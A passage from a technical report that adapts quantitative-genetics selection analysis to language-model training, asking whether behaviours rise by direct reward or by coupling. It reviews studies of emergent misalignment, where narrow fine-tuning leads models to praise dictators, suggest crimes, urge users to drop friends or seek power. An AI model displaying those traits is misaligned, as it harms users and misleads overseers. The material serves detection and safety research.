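A behaviour that training has made almost universal is hard to assess for a different reason: its probability barely varies across copies. Suppose the agent opens the log after 99.9% of failed tests. If a single weight controls that probability, as in the earlier one-weight policy, the probability's standard deviation across copies is about 250 times smaller than at 50%. The standard error of the slope is then 250 times larger, and matching the earlier precision would take about 63,000 times as many copies. The true slope may still be 0.3, since an agent that stopped opening the log would lose that much, but without those extra copies the interval will be very wide and include zero.

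The equivalence test handles this case correctly if the investigator states the bound as return per unit of probability. The interval is then too wide to fit inside the bound, so the behaviour stays undecided. With standard deviation units, the same data give the wrong answer. The gradient in those units is the slope multiplied by the behaviour's standard deviation, so it shrinks 250-fold, while its standard error stays about the same as for any other behaviour. The interval then fits easily between the bounds, and the test classifies an essential behaviour as a hitchhiker because the copies hardly vary in it. To find out whether the reward favoured opening the log, the investigator has to go back to a checkpoint at which the agent still left many logs unopened.

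## Can the verdict cover the whole of training?

A regression measures selection at one checkpoint, but a behaviour may have become more common over thousands of updates. For example, long comments could have been rewarded in the first week of training but not in the last. A regression at the end of training would then correctly give a slope of zero, but the investigator would be wrong to conclude that long comments had only come along with another behaviour that was rewarded.

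Alan Grafen, a British theoretical biologist, raised a related objection to Lande and Arnold's method in *On the uses of data on lifetime reproductive success* (1988). He argued that the method detects "selection in progress", whereas most biologists want to explain adaptation. For example, they ask why male red deer have such big antlers, not whether genes for antler size are becoming more common now. He also thought biologists would learn more about the spots on the hindwings of the butterfly *Maniola jurtina* by adding or removing spots than by measuring their natural variation.

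Svensson replies that the distinction isn't so clear-cut. If a trait is useful at its present level, individuals with more or less of it do worse. This is stabilising selection, a form of selection in progress that the squared terms of the regression can detect. The reply seems right about current usefulness, which is what Grafen meant by adaptation. But a developer who asks why the comments grew longer is asking about the past, and neither the slope nor the curvature at the end of training shows why they grew.

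### A policy that has stopped improving

The gap between present and past selection is widest when training has converged. Plain gradient steps stop changing the policy when ∇J is zero. Since β = K⁻¹A∇J, every selection gradient is then zero too. Testing that raised the return for weeks gets the same slope as comments that never mattered, and with enough copies the equivalence test would pass for both. (The exception is a behaviour near its ceiling, which can keep a steep slope.)

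Svensson's reply suggests looking at the curvature instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slope of return on testing fell steadily from 0.5 to zero as testing rose by 5 units. At the end, the curvature γ is −0.1 for testing and zero for comments that never affected return. This difference is hard to measure with small perturbations. If testing has a standard deviation of 0.02 across copies, a slope of 0.5 spreads the returns by 0.01, whereas the curvature spreads them by only about 0.00003. Detecting the curvature as confidently as the slope would take about 125,000 times as many copies.

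Even a clear curvature wouldn't show what caused the behaviour to increase. Comments might have grown longer only because their length was correlated with another behaviour that was rewarded, then become useful once the agent learned to consult them. The return would then peak at some intermediate length, even though reward for the comments themselves hadn't caused them to lengthen.

### Reading selection back from change

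The historical question is harder for biologists who study fossils, because they can't measure the fitness of extinct animals. Lauder, Leroi and Rose (1993), in *Adaptations and History*, warn that genetic correlations among traits, performance and fitness make past selection difficult to infer from comparisons between species, particularly when a trait has arisen only once.

In 1979, Lande proposed a way to take the correlations into account. The breeder's equation predicts change from selection, Δz = Gβ, so if we know the change and G, we can solve for the selection:

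β = G⁻¹Δz.

The *net selection gradient* over many generations is the sum of the gradients in each generation. Calculating it requires only the change in the average traits and the average of G over the period.

Lande applied this theory to brain and body size, which are genetically correlated. He suggested that the correlation was weaker in primates, at around 0.2, than in other mammals, and that this had allowed human ancestors to evolve brains that were large for their bodies.

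Grabowski (2016), in *Bigger Brains Led to Bigger Bodies?*, used Lande's formula on four transitions in human evolution. One runs from *Australopithecus afarensis*, which lived more than three million years ago, to early *Homo erectus*. Average brain mass rose from 462 to 775 grams and average body mass from 39 to 51 kilograms. Grabowski estimated that selection had strongly favoured larger brains and had not favoured larger bodies. The growth in body size may have been entirely a correlated response, although someone looking only at the fossils would naturally suppose that selection had favoured both.

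The two-trait version of the formula shows what this conclusion depends on (the calculation is added here for illustration). Let brain size be trait 1 and body size trait 2. Then

β₂ = (G₁₁Δz₂ − G₁₂Δz₁) / (G₁₁G₂₂ − G₁₂²),

which is positive only if Δz₂/Δz₁ is greater than G₁₂/G₁₁. The second ratio is the amount of body size that comes with each unit of brain size when selection acts on brains alone. On the logarithmic scale that Grabowski used, bodies grew 0.51 times as much as brains in the transition to *Homo erectus*. In the next transition, to *Homo heidelbergensis*, the figure was 0.63.

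No one can measure G in an extinct species, so Grabowski used two matrices from modern humans: the trait covariance matrix P of 662 people, as a stand-in for G, and an estimate of G from twins. With P, he found direct selection for larger bodies in the transition to *Homo heidelbergensis*. With the twins' G, in which brain and body size are more tightly coupled, he found selection for smaller bodies in both transitions, even though bodies grew. He suggests treating the two sets of results as bounds. Both support brain size as the main target of selection, but the sign of selection on body size depends on which modern human matrix is used.

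### How constant is G?

Using a borrowed matrix assumes that G has stayed much the same, which *Divergence in evolutionary potential of life history traits among wild populations* calls a "paramount assumption" of quantitative genetic models. The error from a changing G has an exact form. If G_t is the matrix in generation t and Ḡ is its average, then

Σβ_t = Ḡ⁻¹[Δz − Σ(G_t − Ḡ)β_t].

Lande's formula leaves out the last sum. Michael Turelli pointed out in 1988 that this sum could be large if G and β vary together, for example if selection is strongest when a coupling is also strongest.

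Jones, Arnold and Bürger (2004), in *Evolution and Stability of the G-Matrix on a Landscape*, used simulations to test how much this matters. Each simulated population had two traits that depended on the same 50 genes, and the best combination of traits moved at a steady rate. Lande's formula performed very well when they knew the true average of G, so Turelli's term was usually small. But the final matrix only roughly matched the average, and a biologist with fossils and a living species has only the final matrix.

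Evidence from real organisms suggests that the direction of G often lasts longer than its size. In *Adaptive radiation along a deeply conserved genetic line of least resistance*, McGlothlin, Kobiela and colleagues (2018) estimated G for eight skeletal traits in seven species of *Anolis* lizard, using X-rays of 2,904 laboratory-bred young. After the lineages had been separate for 20 to 40 million years, the combination of traits with the most genetic variance was still similar across all seven species, though the total variance had changed.

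Strong selection can change G much faster. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* describes an experiment on *Brassica rapa*, a relative of the turnip. In a line bred for tallness, the genetic variance in height fell to about 2.8 cm², compared with about 23 cm² in both the unselected line and the line bred for shortness. The main axis of G also turned away from height. There are too few studies of natural populations to say which case is typical. *Introduced populations of ragweed show as much evolutionary potential as native populations* found that G was largely stable between continents but cautioned against generalizing from existing studies.

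A stable main axis isn't enough for the brain and body calculation, because the ratio G₁₂/G₁₁ can shift when the variance along another axis changes, even if both axes keep their directions.

Selection can also leave evidence of its target in G. In *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, Cai (2026) divided the genetic variance of 25 wing traits in fruit flies by the variance that new mutations add each generation. Wing size had the lowest ratio, 72, compared with a median of 347 for the other traits, which would make sense if selection had acted mainly on size and used up its variation. In Cai's simulations, selecting on size alone produced the same pattern, and selecting on a shape trait instead gave that trait the lowest ratio. A finished policy offers no such evidence, because K describes the network's present sensitivities, not a stock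 of variation that selection depletes.

### Adding up over checkpoints

What an investigator may have instead is the policy's own past. If the developer saved checkpoints during training, K and β can be estimated at each one, with perturbed copies or with derivatives. Let η_t be the step size multiplied by the number of steps from checkpoint t to the next. For plain gradient steps, the whole change in behaviour j is then

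Δz_j = Σ_t η_t K_jj,t β_j,t + Σ_t η_t Σ_{i≠j} K_ji,t β_i,t + R_j.

The first sum is the direct effect of selection, the second is the correlated response, and R_j is the remainder. For another optimiser with metric M, the entries of AMAᵀ replace those of ηK. The derivation is this report's own, but it splits change in the same way as Grabowski's analysis, without borrowing a matrix.

Suppose the invented coding agent's K = [[4, 3], [3, 9]] stays constant through two phases of training, each with η_t = 1. In the early phase, the reviewer model gives extra marks for comments, so β = (0.2, 0.3) for testing and commenting. In the later phase, the comments are long enough that adding more earns nothing, and β = (0.5, 0).

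| Phase | Direct rise in comments | Correlated response to testing | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Later | 9 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.8 |

Direct selection produced 2.7 units of the 4.8-unit rise in comments, or 56%. A regression at the end of training would show no direct selection, and an investigator who applied that result to the whole rise would wrongly call the comments a hitchhiker.

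In this case Lande's formula would have given the right answer from the endpoints alone. Testing rose by 1.7 + 2 = 3.7 units, and

K⁻¹(3.7, 4.8) = (0.7, 0.3),

which is the sum of the gradients in the two phases. Multiplying 0.3 by the self-coupling of 9 gives the direct contribution of 2.7 again.

The formula fails when K changes. Suppose comments never affect the return and β is (0.5, 0) throughout, but the coupling between the behaviours falls from 5 in the early phase to 1 in the later phase. Testing rises by 4 units and comments rise by 3, entirely as a correlated response. With the final K, Lande's formula gives comments a net gradient of 0.23 and attributes 2.1 of the 3 units to direct selection. With the average K, it correctly gives comments a net gradient of zero.

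If the slope for testing also falls, from 0.8 to 0.2, even the average K gives the wrong answer. Comments now rise by 4.2 units, and the formula attributes 1.6 of them to direct selection that never happened. This is Turelli's error, and there is reason to expect more of it in training than in nature. Jones and colleagues report Lande's argument that selection in one generation affects G only in the next, so the error should be large only if selection persists over time. Selection usually does persist in training, because the reward stays the same and the slopes change gradually. It has to be measured how steady the couplings are in real networks.

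The net gradient can also hide a reversal in selection. Suppose the early phase is as in the table, with β = (0.2, 0.3), but comments later reduce reward, so that β = (0.5, −0.3). The net gradient for comments is then zero, and their total rise of 2.1 units equals the correlated response. Yet direct selection added 2.7 units in the early phase and removed them in the later one. Only the separate checkpoints can show that the early rise was mostly rewarded.

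### What counts as rising only through coupling

A behaviour rose only because of coupling if its β stayed near or below zero throughout the rise and the correlated responses over the same period account for the increase. A β near zero is not enough alone, because it doesn't explain why the behaviour rose. The behaviours also have to be defined so that the regression doesn't credit a useful behaviour's effect on reward to its consequences, as happened with opening the log when bug-fixing was held fixed.

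"Near zero" needs a bound here too, and the natural place for it is the total direct contribution. An investigator might require the upper confidence limit to be below a tenth of the rise, or 0.48 units in an example with a rise of 4.8. Checking many checkpoints need not require more copies in total. If the investigator divides the earlier figure of 5,900 copies among ten equally spaced checkpoints, with K and the residual scatter unchanged, the 90% interval for comments is about ±0.05 at each checkpoint. Using just one of these checkpoints to represent the whole run would leave the direct contribution uncertain by ±0.94 units, about twice the limit. But the errors are independent across checkpoints, so the interval for the direct contribution over the whole run is about ±0.30 units, the same as if β had been constant and all the copies had come from one checkpoint. The investigator should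 also add up the direct terms over shorter stretches of the rise, in case an early reward and a later penalty cancel.

The checkpoints have to be close together while the behaviour is rising. In the earlier example of a policy with one weight w, a behaviour's probability p climbs from about 0.001 to 0.5 as w goes from −7 to 0, a rise of 0.50. Multiplying the slope of p at the start by the change in w predicts a rise of only 0.006, and using the average of the slopes at the two ends instead predicts 0.88. With eight checkpoints, one at each whole-number value of w, averaging the slopes at neighbouring checkpoints gives 0.499. If a behaviour was almost absent for most of training, most of the checkpoints therefore need to fall in the short period when it rose quickly.

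An investigator can use the saved parameters to check, without using the reward, whether the checkpoints are close enough together. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, the investigator averages each behaviour's gradient over the two and multiplies it by the difference between their parameters, Δθ. If the products don't add up to the measured rise in the behaviour, the checkpoints are too far apart or the gradients are inaccurate. If they do, but the direct and correlated terms add up to less than the rise, the parameters moved for some reason that the regression missed.

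One candidate is an explicit penalty, such as weight decay or the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the investigator regresses reward alone, the effect of the penalty for moving away falls in the remainder. Regressing the full training objective moves that effect into the direct and correlated terms. Weight decay acts on the parameters by a known rule, so the investigator can calculate its effect on each behaviour.

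Momentum, like weight decay, is part of the bias term in Frank's law. It mostly shifts change from one interval to the next, and an investigator can calculate its effect too if the developer saved the optimiser's running averages.

Noise from the choice of training batches adds up more slowly than a steady push. Suppose the noise moves comments at each step by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, while coupling to testing pushes them up by 0.00048. The push is about 20 times smaller than the noise at any one step, but after 10,000 steps it has added 4.8 units, while the noise has typically moved comments by only about 1 unit in either direction. Noise could therefore explain a remainder of 1 unit, but a remainder of 4 would need another explanation.

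An unmeasured behaviour could provide that explanation. For example, re-reading the task might have raised the return and been coupled to commenting. The correlated response in commenting would then appear in the remainder if the investigator calculates β correctly for the measured behaviours, or partly in a false slope for comments if the regression omits re-reading. In the first case, the comments may well be hitchhikers, but the investigator can't yet identify the rewarded behaviour they came along with. The verdict should remain undecided until a newly measured behaviour accounts for the missing rise.

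## Does measured coupling predict which behaviours move together?

The equation Δz = ηKβ describes only one small step, so only experiments can show whether gradients measured at one point predict the results of a long training run. The most direct test comes from *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers instead of collecting reward. The log-probability of the examples replaces the return, and coupling works the same way.

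### Emergent misalignment as a correlated response

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. They fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, and it then praised dictators and suggested crimes when asked about unrelated topics. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When the team presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

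Writing insecure code is the targeted behaviour here, and the change in other answers is a correlated response. The training examples contain no questions about dictators or crime, so the objective doesn't act directly on answers to them. This makes direct selection easier to rule out than in most cases, because an investigator doesn't need to estimate β. An investigator would still have to test whether gradients measured in advance predict how much those answers change.

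### A forecast from the first step

Nadaf ran this test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available model. For each of a set of questions unrelated to code, Nadaf prepared one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length. The *margin* on question i is

m_i = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer).

A rise in the margin means the misaligned answer has become relatively more likely. The measure works even when sampling never produces such an answer. Before fine-tuning, none of 400 sampled answers was misaligned, so a gradient estimated from those samples would have been zero.

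The forecast uses the first update that fine-tuning would make. Adam has no running averages yet at that point, so it divides each entry of the gradient by its own size and keeps only the sign. Every parameter moves by the same amount, up or down. If u is the list of signs, the predicted change in the margin is proportional to

R_i = ∇m_i · u.

This is one entry of AΔθ, with the margins as the behaviours and Adam's first step as the parameter change. Nadaf computed R_i before any training, fine-tuned the model with three seeds on insecure code and three on the educational version, and measured the margins again at six checkpoints. A regression of the change in margin on R_i, over 75 groups of related questions, gave the results below for three of the checkpoints. (A rise of one nat, the unit of natural logarithms, multiplies the odds by about 2.7.)

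| Step | Slope, insecure code (millionths) | Correlation, insecure | Correlation, educational | Mean rise in margin, insecure | Mean rise in margin, educational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.57 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 37.4 nats | 34.5 nats |
| 100 | 1.54 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 38.7 nats | 34.8 nats |
| 375 | 1.60 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 39.5 nats | 35.0 nats |

The correlation stayed between 0.77 and 0.80 across all checkpoints and both datasets, so a measurement taken before training accounted for about 60% of the variation in how far the margins moved. Nadaf concludes that the pattern was set at the start and did not emerge partway through training.

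The nearly constant slope is less impressive than it looks because the margins hardly moved after step 20. By then, the insecure-code runs had made 95% of their rise to step 375. The later checkpoints mostly repeat the first one, so the forecast effectively covers about 20 steps.

### Movable questions

R_i mostly predicted how easily each question's margin would move, whatever the training data. Its values for insecure code and for the educational version correlated at 0.99, and the values for one dataset predicted movement under the other nearly as well. Some margins shift easily under any fine-tuning, perhaps partly because a margin sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so margins for longer answers can change more. A breeder who knows only which traits have large genetic variances could make a similar forecast, which would be just as uninformative about the effects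 of a particular selection programme.

The difference between the two datasets is a better test. R_i was higher for insecure code in 69% of the question groups, and the average gap was about 7% of the level the datasets shared. Multiplying that gap by the regression slope (a calculation added here) gives a prediction that insecure code would raise the margins by about 2 nats more than the educational version. The measured difference was 2.9 nats at step 20 and 4.5 at step 375, so the prediction was in the right direction but less than half the eventual size.

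Comparisons between different kinds of text went worse. The table gives the average cosine between the margin's gradient and several directions in parameter space. (The cosine is the inner product divided by the lengths of the two vectors.)

| Direction | Cosine with the margin's gradient |
|---|---|
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step on the educational version | 0.0179 |
| First step on secure code | 0.0184 |
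| First step on harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| First step on insecure code with prompts and answers mismatched | 0.0317 |
| Whole weight change of three misaligned models | 0.0028 to 0.0037 |
| Random signs | 0.000003 |

A cosine of 0.02 is thousands of times larger than chance would produce with about ten billion parameters. But harmless chat has a larger cosine than insecure code, so a developer who ranked datasets by their coupling with misalignment would have rejected the chat first. Nadaf doesn't establish why every direction built from real text raises the margin.

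The two groups of runs were also in the wrong order when compared by their judged answers. The margins had risen more with insecure code, but after fine-tuning, a judge model rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers as misaligned in the insecure-code runs and 4.5% to 8.0% in the educational runs.

In another experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on bad data from four domains, and separately on a harmless mixture of the same size and spread. The log-probability of the prepared misaligned answers rose by 128 nats with the bad data and 115 with the harmless data, but the judge found 26.9% of the model's own answers misaligned after the bad data and 1.0% after the harmless data. So an accurate forecast of log-probabilities can still fail to predict conduct. This is a reason to score what policies do when regressing return on behaviour, even though a margin is easier to differentiate.

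### Blocking a direction in the activations

Nadaf also tried to stop the correlated response. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as carefully cautious. Nadaf then compared the model's *activations*, the numbers each layer computes while processing text. Since the answers were identical, differences in their activations came from the instructions. At each of three layers, Nadaf kept up to four main directions of difference, out of 5,120 dimensions, and calls them a persona subspace.

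In the main experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while a filter removed these directions from the activations at every step. The filter was off during testing. A second experiment removed the same directions from the gradient instead, so that the weights could not change along them. This experiment trained only two kinds of weight matrix, so it has its own baseline.

| What the filter removed during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Bad advice in the trained domain |
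|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% | 90% |
| Persona subspace, from the activations | 0.0% | 0% |
| Random subspace, from the activations | 27.5% | 89% |
| Nothing (two kinds of matrix trained) | 26.7% | 80% |
| Persona subspace, from the weight gradient | 26.6% | 82% |
| Everything except the persona subspace, from the weight gradient | 11.5% | 51% |

A fall from 27.7% to zero over 2,100 answers is a large effect, and the random subspace shows that removing any few directions isn't enough to produce it. But the model also stopped giving bad financial advice, the behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach. A correlated response disappears whenever the targeted behaviour stops responding to training, whether or not the link between them has changed. Breaking a coupling means bringing K₁₂ in the coupling matrix to zero while K₁₁ stays large, and here both may have fallen to near zero. Nadaf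 adds that both columns use the same alignment scale, so anything that improves alignment generally will lower both. The experiment doesn't show whether the filter blocked misalignment in particular or the capacity to adopt any bad character.

The failure of the gradient filter might seem to count against any explanation in terms of weights. It doesn't, as a short calculation added here shows. Let g be the gradient of the training objective and Π the projection onto the removed weight directions. With plain gradient steps, the filter changes the movement of the margin from η∇m·g to

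η∇m·(I − Π)g = η∇m·g − η∇m·Πg.

The filter removes only the last term. If the removed directions contribute little to the inner product, an account based on the whole gradient predicts that the filter will have almost no effect. Nadaf reports that these weight directions overlapped with the misalignment direction about as much as expected by chance. A direction that matters in the activations need not be the direction in which the weights move, because many different weight changes in earlier layers can produce the same shift in activations.

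The finished models are a bigger problem for a first-order account. The cosine between their total weight change and the margin's gradient is five to seven times smaller than the cosine for a first step on insecure code, even though these are the models that are actually misaligned. They were trained on medical, financial and sports advice, so the comparison with code is rough, but it suggests that most of their weight change was in directions that the gradient at the starting point doesn't identify. Explaining the change over the whole of training would require the margin's gradient at successive checkpoints, which Nadaf didn't measure.

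All of this comes from one model of one size. Nadaf also cites a study by Schreiber and Goldstein in which emergent misalignment largely failed to reproduce across openly available models.

### Couplings created by documents

The persona experiments start from the couplings a model already has. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) creates new ones, which makes it possible to compare the same model with and without a coupling. The paper uses three invented characters with two traits each. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends.

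In the first stage, the researchers trained a model on 1,000 documents, such as encyclopedia entries and news articles, about one character, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. In the second stage, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that showed only the first trait, such as explanations in the duck's voice. Then they checked 100 of its responses for the second trait. They ran this procedure on Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B.

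The second trait never appeared after the document stage alone or the second stage alone. After both stages, it appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, depending on the character and the model. For example, a model fine-tuned only to explain science like a duck began telling users to let their friendships drift away.

The second trait appeared in 49% to 93% of responses when Hahm and colleagues taught Qwen3.5-9B the matching trait in the second stage, but in at most 10% when they taught it a neighbouring trait, such as a love of eagles or an interest in chemistry. So the coupling is quite specific, and general damage from extra fine-tuning doesn't explain it. A developer who tests the model before the second stage sees nothing unusual.

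In the reverse direction, teaching one trait brought out the other for two characters. Teaching the love of acacias brought out the love of owls in 100% of responses, and teaching the wish to conquer humanity brought out the interest in quantum mechanics in 97%. But teaching the model to discourage friendships never brought out the duck's voice. The training answers for that trait were in an ordinary voice, so training may have selected directly against the duck's voice. If so, the two traits could be coupled in both directions, with that selection cancelling the effect in one.

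Couplings also formed in chains. The researchers added documents that linked the second trait to a third, and checked that no document described the first and third together. Fine-tuning on the first trait then produced the third in 64% to 100% of responses. Ducky's third trait, for example, was recommending whisky as a present for classmates.

A chain of this kind doesn't follow from first-order coupling. Suppose the gradients of the three traits are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The inner product is 1 for the first and second traits and for the second and third, but 0 for the first and third. A small step that raises the first trait would then raise the second but leave the third unchanged. So either the documents gave the first and third traits a coupling of their own, or K changed during training. Hahm and colleagues didn't measure gradients, but someone could test which explanation is right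 by computing the inner products before and after the document stage, using margins because the traits are absent from the model's answers at that point.

### Persona, lost safety training or shared components

A misaligned model's bad advice may be linked to the rest of its conduct because both depend on a shared persona. Many of a writer's traits occur together in the text a model learns from, so the network may have an internal variable for the kind of character it is writing as, which narrow training shifts.

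Nadaf's injection experiment supports this. Adding the main persona direction to the original model's activations, with no fine-tuning, made 45.4% of its answers misaligned at the highest planned dose, where 98% of answers were still coherent. A random direction of the same length produced no misaligned answers. But removing the subspace from an already misaligned model only cut the rate from 27.9% to 17.7%, so the persona may not be the only cause of the misalignment.

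In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the persona account by fine-tuning two models on answers written in an evil character and comparing them with models fine-tuned on incorrect advice. The evil-character data caused much more misalignment and left scores on a general knowledge test almost unchanged, whereas incorrect advice lowered those scores and caused almost no misalignment. This counts against the idea that misalignment is a side effect of corrupted knowledge. It is weaker evidence for a persona, because answers in an evil character are also more openly harmful. The near-zero result for incorrect advice also depends on the experimental setup, since Nadaf measured 27.7% misalignment after fine-tuning one of the same two models on bad financial advice, with different data and a different scoring rule.

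A second explanation is that narrow training erodes earlier safety training. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared a misaligned coding model with two earlier versions of it, the base model and the version trained to be a safe assistant. The misaligned model and the base model gave harmful answers similar probabilities, while the safe version gave them lower ones. Giordani also found that the gradients for identical insecure code under the ordinary and educational framings were often orthogonal or opposed.

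Giordani's result seems to contradict Nadaf's finding that both framings push the margin the same way, but Giordani centred the gradients first. If this meant subtracting the average over both datasets, it removed the shared part that dominates Nadaf's readings. With equal numbers of examples, the two group averages would then point in exactly opposite directions by construction, so this would be weak evidence of a real conflict.

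Wear on safety training can't be the whole explanation. It is hard to reconcile with the specific couplings that Hahm and colleagues created, or with Nadaf's harmless mixture, which changed the log-probabilities a lot but caused almost no misaligned behaviour. In Nadaf's mixture experiments, the prepared aligned answers also became more likely, which a simple loosening of safety training wouldn't predict.

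The third explanation concerns the network's parts. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied *attention heads*, the components that move information between positions in a text. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked the heads by how far each pushed the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output lowered misalignment:

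| Training data | Before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The rates come from only nine questions with 16 answers each, and all three models started from the same network, so the same heads might not matter in other networks. The result is also compatible with the persona explanation, because the heads could be where the network computes the persona. Shared heads are a plausible physical basis for coupling, but they don't explain why bad medical advice and hostility to humans use the same ones.

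The persona account currently fits the evidence best, mainly because it explains why the framing matters. The same insecure code implies a careless or hostile author in one setting and a teacher in another. If the account is right, coupling depends on both the behaviour the training text demonstrates and what the text implies about its author. Defining a behaviour as "writes insecure code" would then combine two behaviours with different couplings.

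### Reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning is an imperfect guide to training on reward. Training on an example answer raises the probability of everything in it, including its tone and length. Under reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training favours those that score better than the others. The couplings that matter may therefore differ between the two methods.

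Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) offer the broadest comparison in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They tried to raise each of 24 traits, including cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking, in three language models. Their methods included supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers and GRPO with a judge model's score for the trait as the reward. After each run they measured all the other traits. Across all methods, the average change in the other traits was about a quarter of the change in the target.

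Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO changed untargeted traits differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.42 between their effects. GRPO's side effects in one model were easier to predict from its side effects in other models (0.63). Evidence from supervised fine-tuning, including nearly all the work on emergent misalignment described above, may therefore be unreliable for predicting the side effects of reward-based training.

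The coupling matrix K is symmetric, because the inner product of two gradients doesn't depend on their order. If rewarding spitefulness raises power-seeking, then rewarding power-seeking should raise spitefulness by the same amount, for small plain gradient steps of equal size and with each trait rewarded and measured in the same units. Hunter and colleagues also tested this symmetry, though they don't present it as a test of K. They predicted each side effect from the one measured in the reverse direction. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the measured effects under GRPO, but only 0.18 under supervised fine-tuning.

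We would expect this from coupling. A GRPO run that uses the trait's own score as reward is close to the case in the equation where β is positive for one trait and zero for the rest. Supervised examples also reinforce other features of the example answers, which may differ between the two directions. The evidence is indirect because symmetry can have other causes. Two traits that overlap in meaning, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, will raise each other's scores even without shared parameters. Each combination of trait, method and model also had only one run. Some changes appeared whichever trait the researchers targeted, and this drift moved one of the models towards its base version.

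Work on *gradient interference* measures inner products more directly, but between tasks instead of behaviours. Two tasks interfere when a step that helps one harms the other. To first order, this happens when their gradients have a negative inner product. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a small reasoning model separately on mathematics, science, logic and coding, and compared the resulting weight changes. The cosines between changes for different tasks were around 0.1 or more in magnitude under supervised fine-tuning, but averaged about 0.00001 under GRPO.

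Part of their explanation is algebraic. GRPO samples G answers to a question and gives each one an advantage Â_k, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantages add up to zero. If s_k is the gradient of the log-probability of answer k and s̄ is the average of these gradients, then

(1/G) Σ_k Â_k s_k = (1/G) Σ_k Â_k (s_k − s̄).

Under GRPO, any direction that all the answers share cancels out, but in supervised fine-tuning it remains, because training raises the probability of every example. Nadaf's unexplained baseline, in which any real text raises the margin, could be such a shared direction. If it is, measured coupling might be more informative under GRPO than under supervised fine-tuning, though nobody seems to have checked.

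Zhu and colleagues report that training on mathematics with GRPO raised science accuracy from 34.9% to 42.5%, while training on science itself raised it to 48.5%. Mathematics training therefore produced 56% of the gain from direct training, even though the two weight updates were nearly orthogonal. If each update pointed along the gradient of its own task's accuracy, and the two were similar in length, the first-order prediction for that share would be 0.001%.

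The likely reason is that a weight change contains much more than the useful gradient. Suppose only one part in 100,000 of each update's squared length improves accuracy and the rest is unrelated noise. The cosine between the two tasks' updates would then be 0.00001 even if their useful parts were identical. (This calculation and the prediction above are this report's own.) The transfer could then come from something general, such as putting answers in the form the grader expects. The cosine between two finished updates is therefore a poor measure of coupling. The inner product of one task's update with the other task's accuracy gradient would be better, because the update's noise mostly cancels out.

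Gradient size can mislead in the same way. To first order, a plain step along a task's own gradient should raise the task's return in proportion to the gradient's squared length. But Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, found that some tasks produce much larger gradients than others during reinforcement learning even though the model learns no more on them, and sometimes much less. Even the direct term of the equation can therefore be wrong when estimated from raw gradients. One possible reason for the mismatch is sampling noise, which also inflates estimates of K's diagonal.

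It also may be that measured conflict does little harm. One family of methods removes the conflicting part of each task's gradient before the update. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites large studies in which ordinary training did just as well as these methods once researchers had tuned the weight of each task. If negative inner products between gradients were a major obstacle, removing them should have worked better than tuning the weights.

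No published study seems to have computed K for a set of behaviours in a language model, trained the model on reward and compared the predicted correlated responses with the measured ones. Hunter and colleagues have already measured the responses to GRPO, for up to 552 ordered pairs of traits in each model. Predicting them would also require the gradient of each trait's average score in the untrained model, which can be calculated from sampled answers and the judge's ratings using the formula E[b_j ∇log π]. To be useful, K would have to predict a model's side effects better than the 0.63 that Hunter and colleagues obtained from the effects of the same training on other models.

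## Which experiments would confirm that a behaviour is a hitchhiker?

Biologists can check a selection gradient by changing the trait itself. Malte Andersson did this in Kenya with male long-tailed widowbirds, whose tails are about half a metre long. *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird* (Andersson, 1982) reports his test of whether females prefer the longer tails.

According to Knowledge (XXG)'s *Long-tailed widowbird*, an online encyclopedia article, Andersson counted the nests in 36 males' territories and sorted the males into nine groups of four with similar tails and territories. In each group he cut one randomly chosen male's tail to about 14 cm and glued the removed feathers to another male's tail. The remaining males were controls, some of which received only coloured leg rings, while others had their feathers cut and glued back. In *Revisiting Andersson 1982*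 (2017), an interview with Hari Sridhar, Andersson recalls that he first planned to use only ringed birds as controls, then worried that cutting and gluing might itself have an effect.

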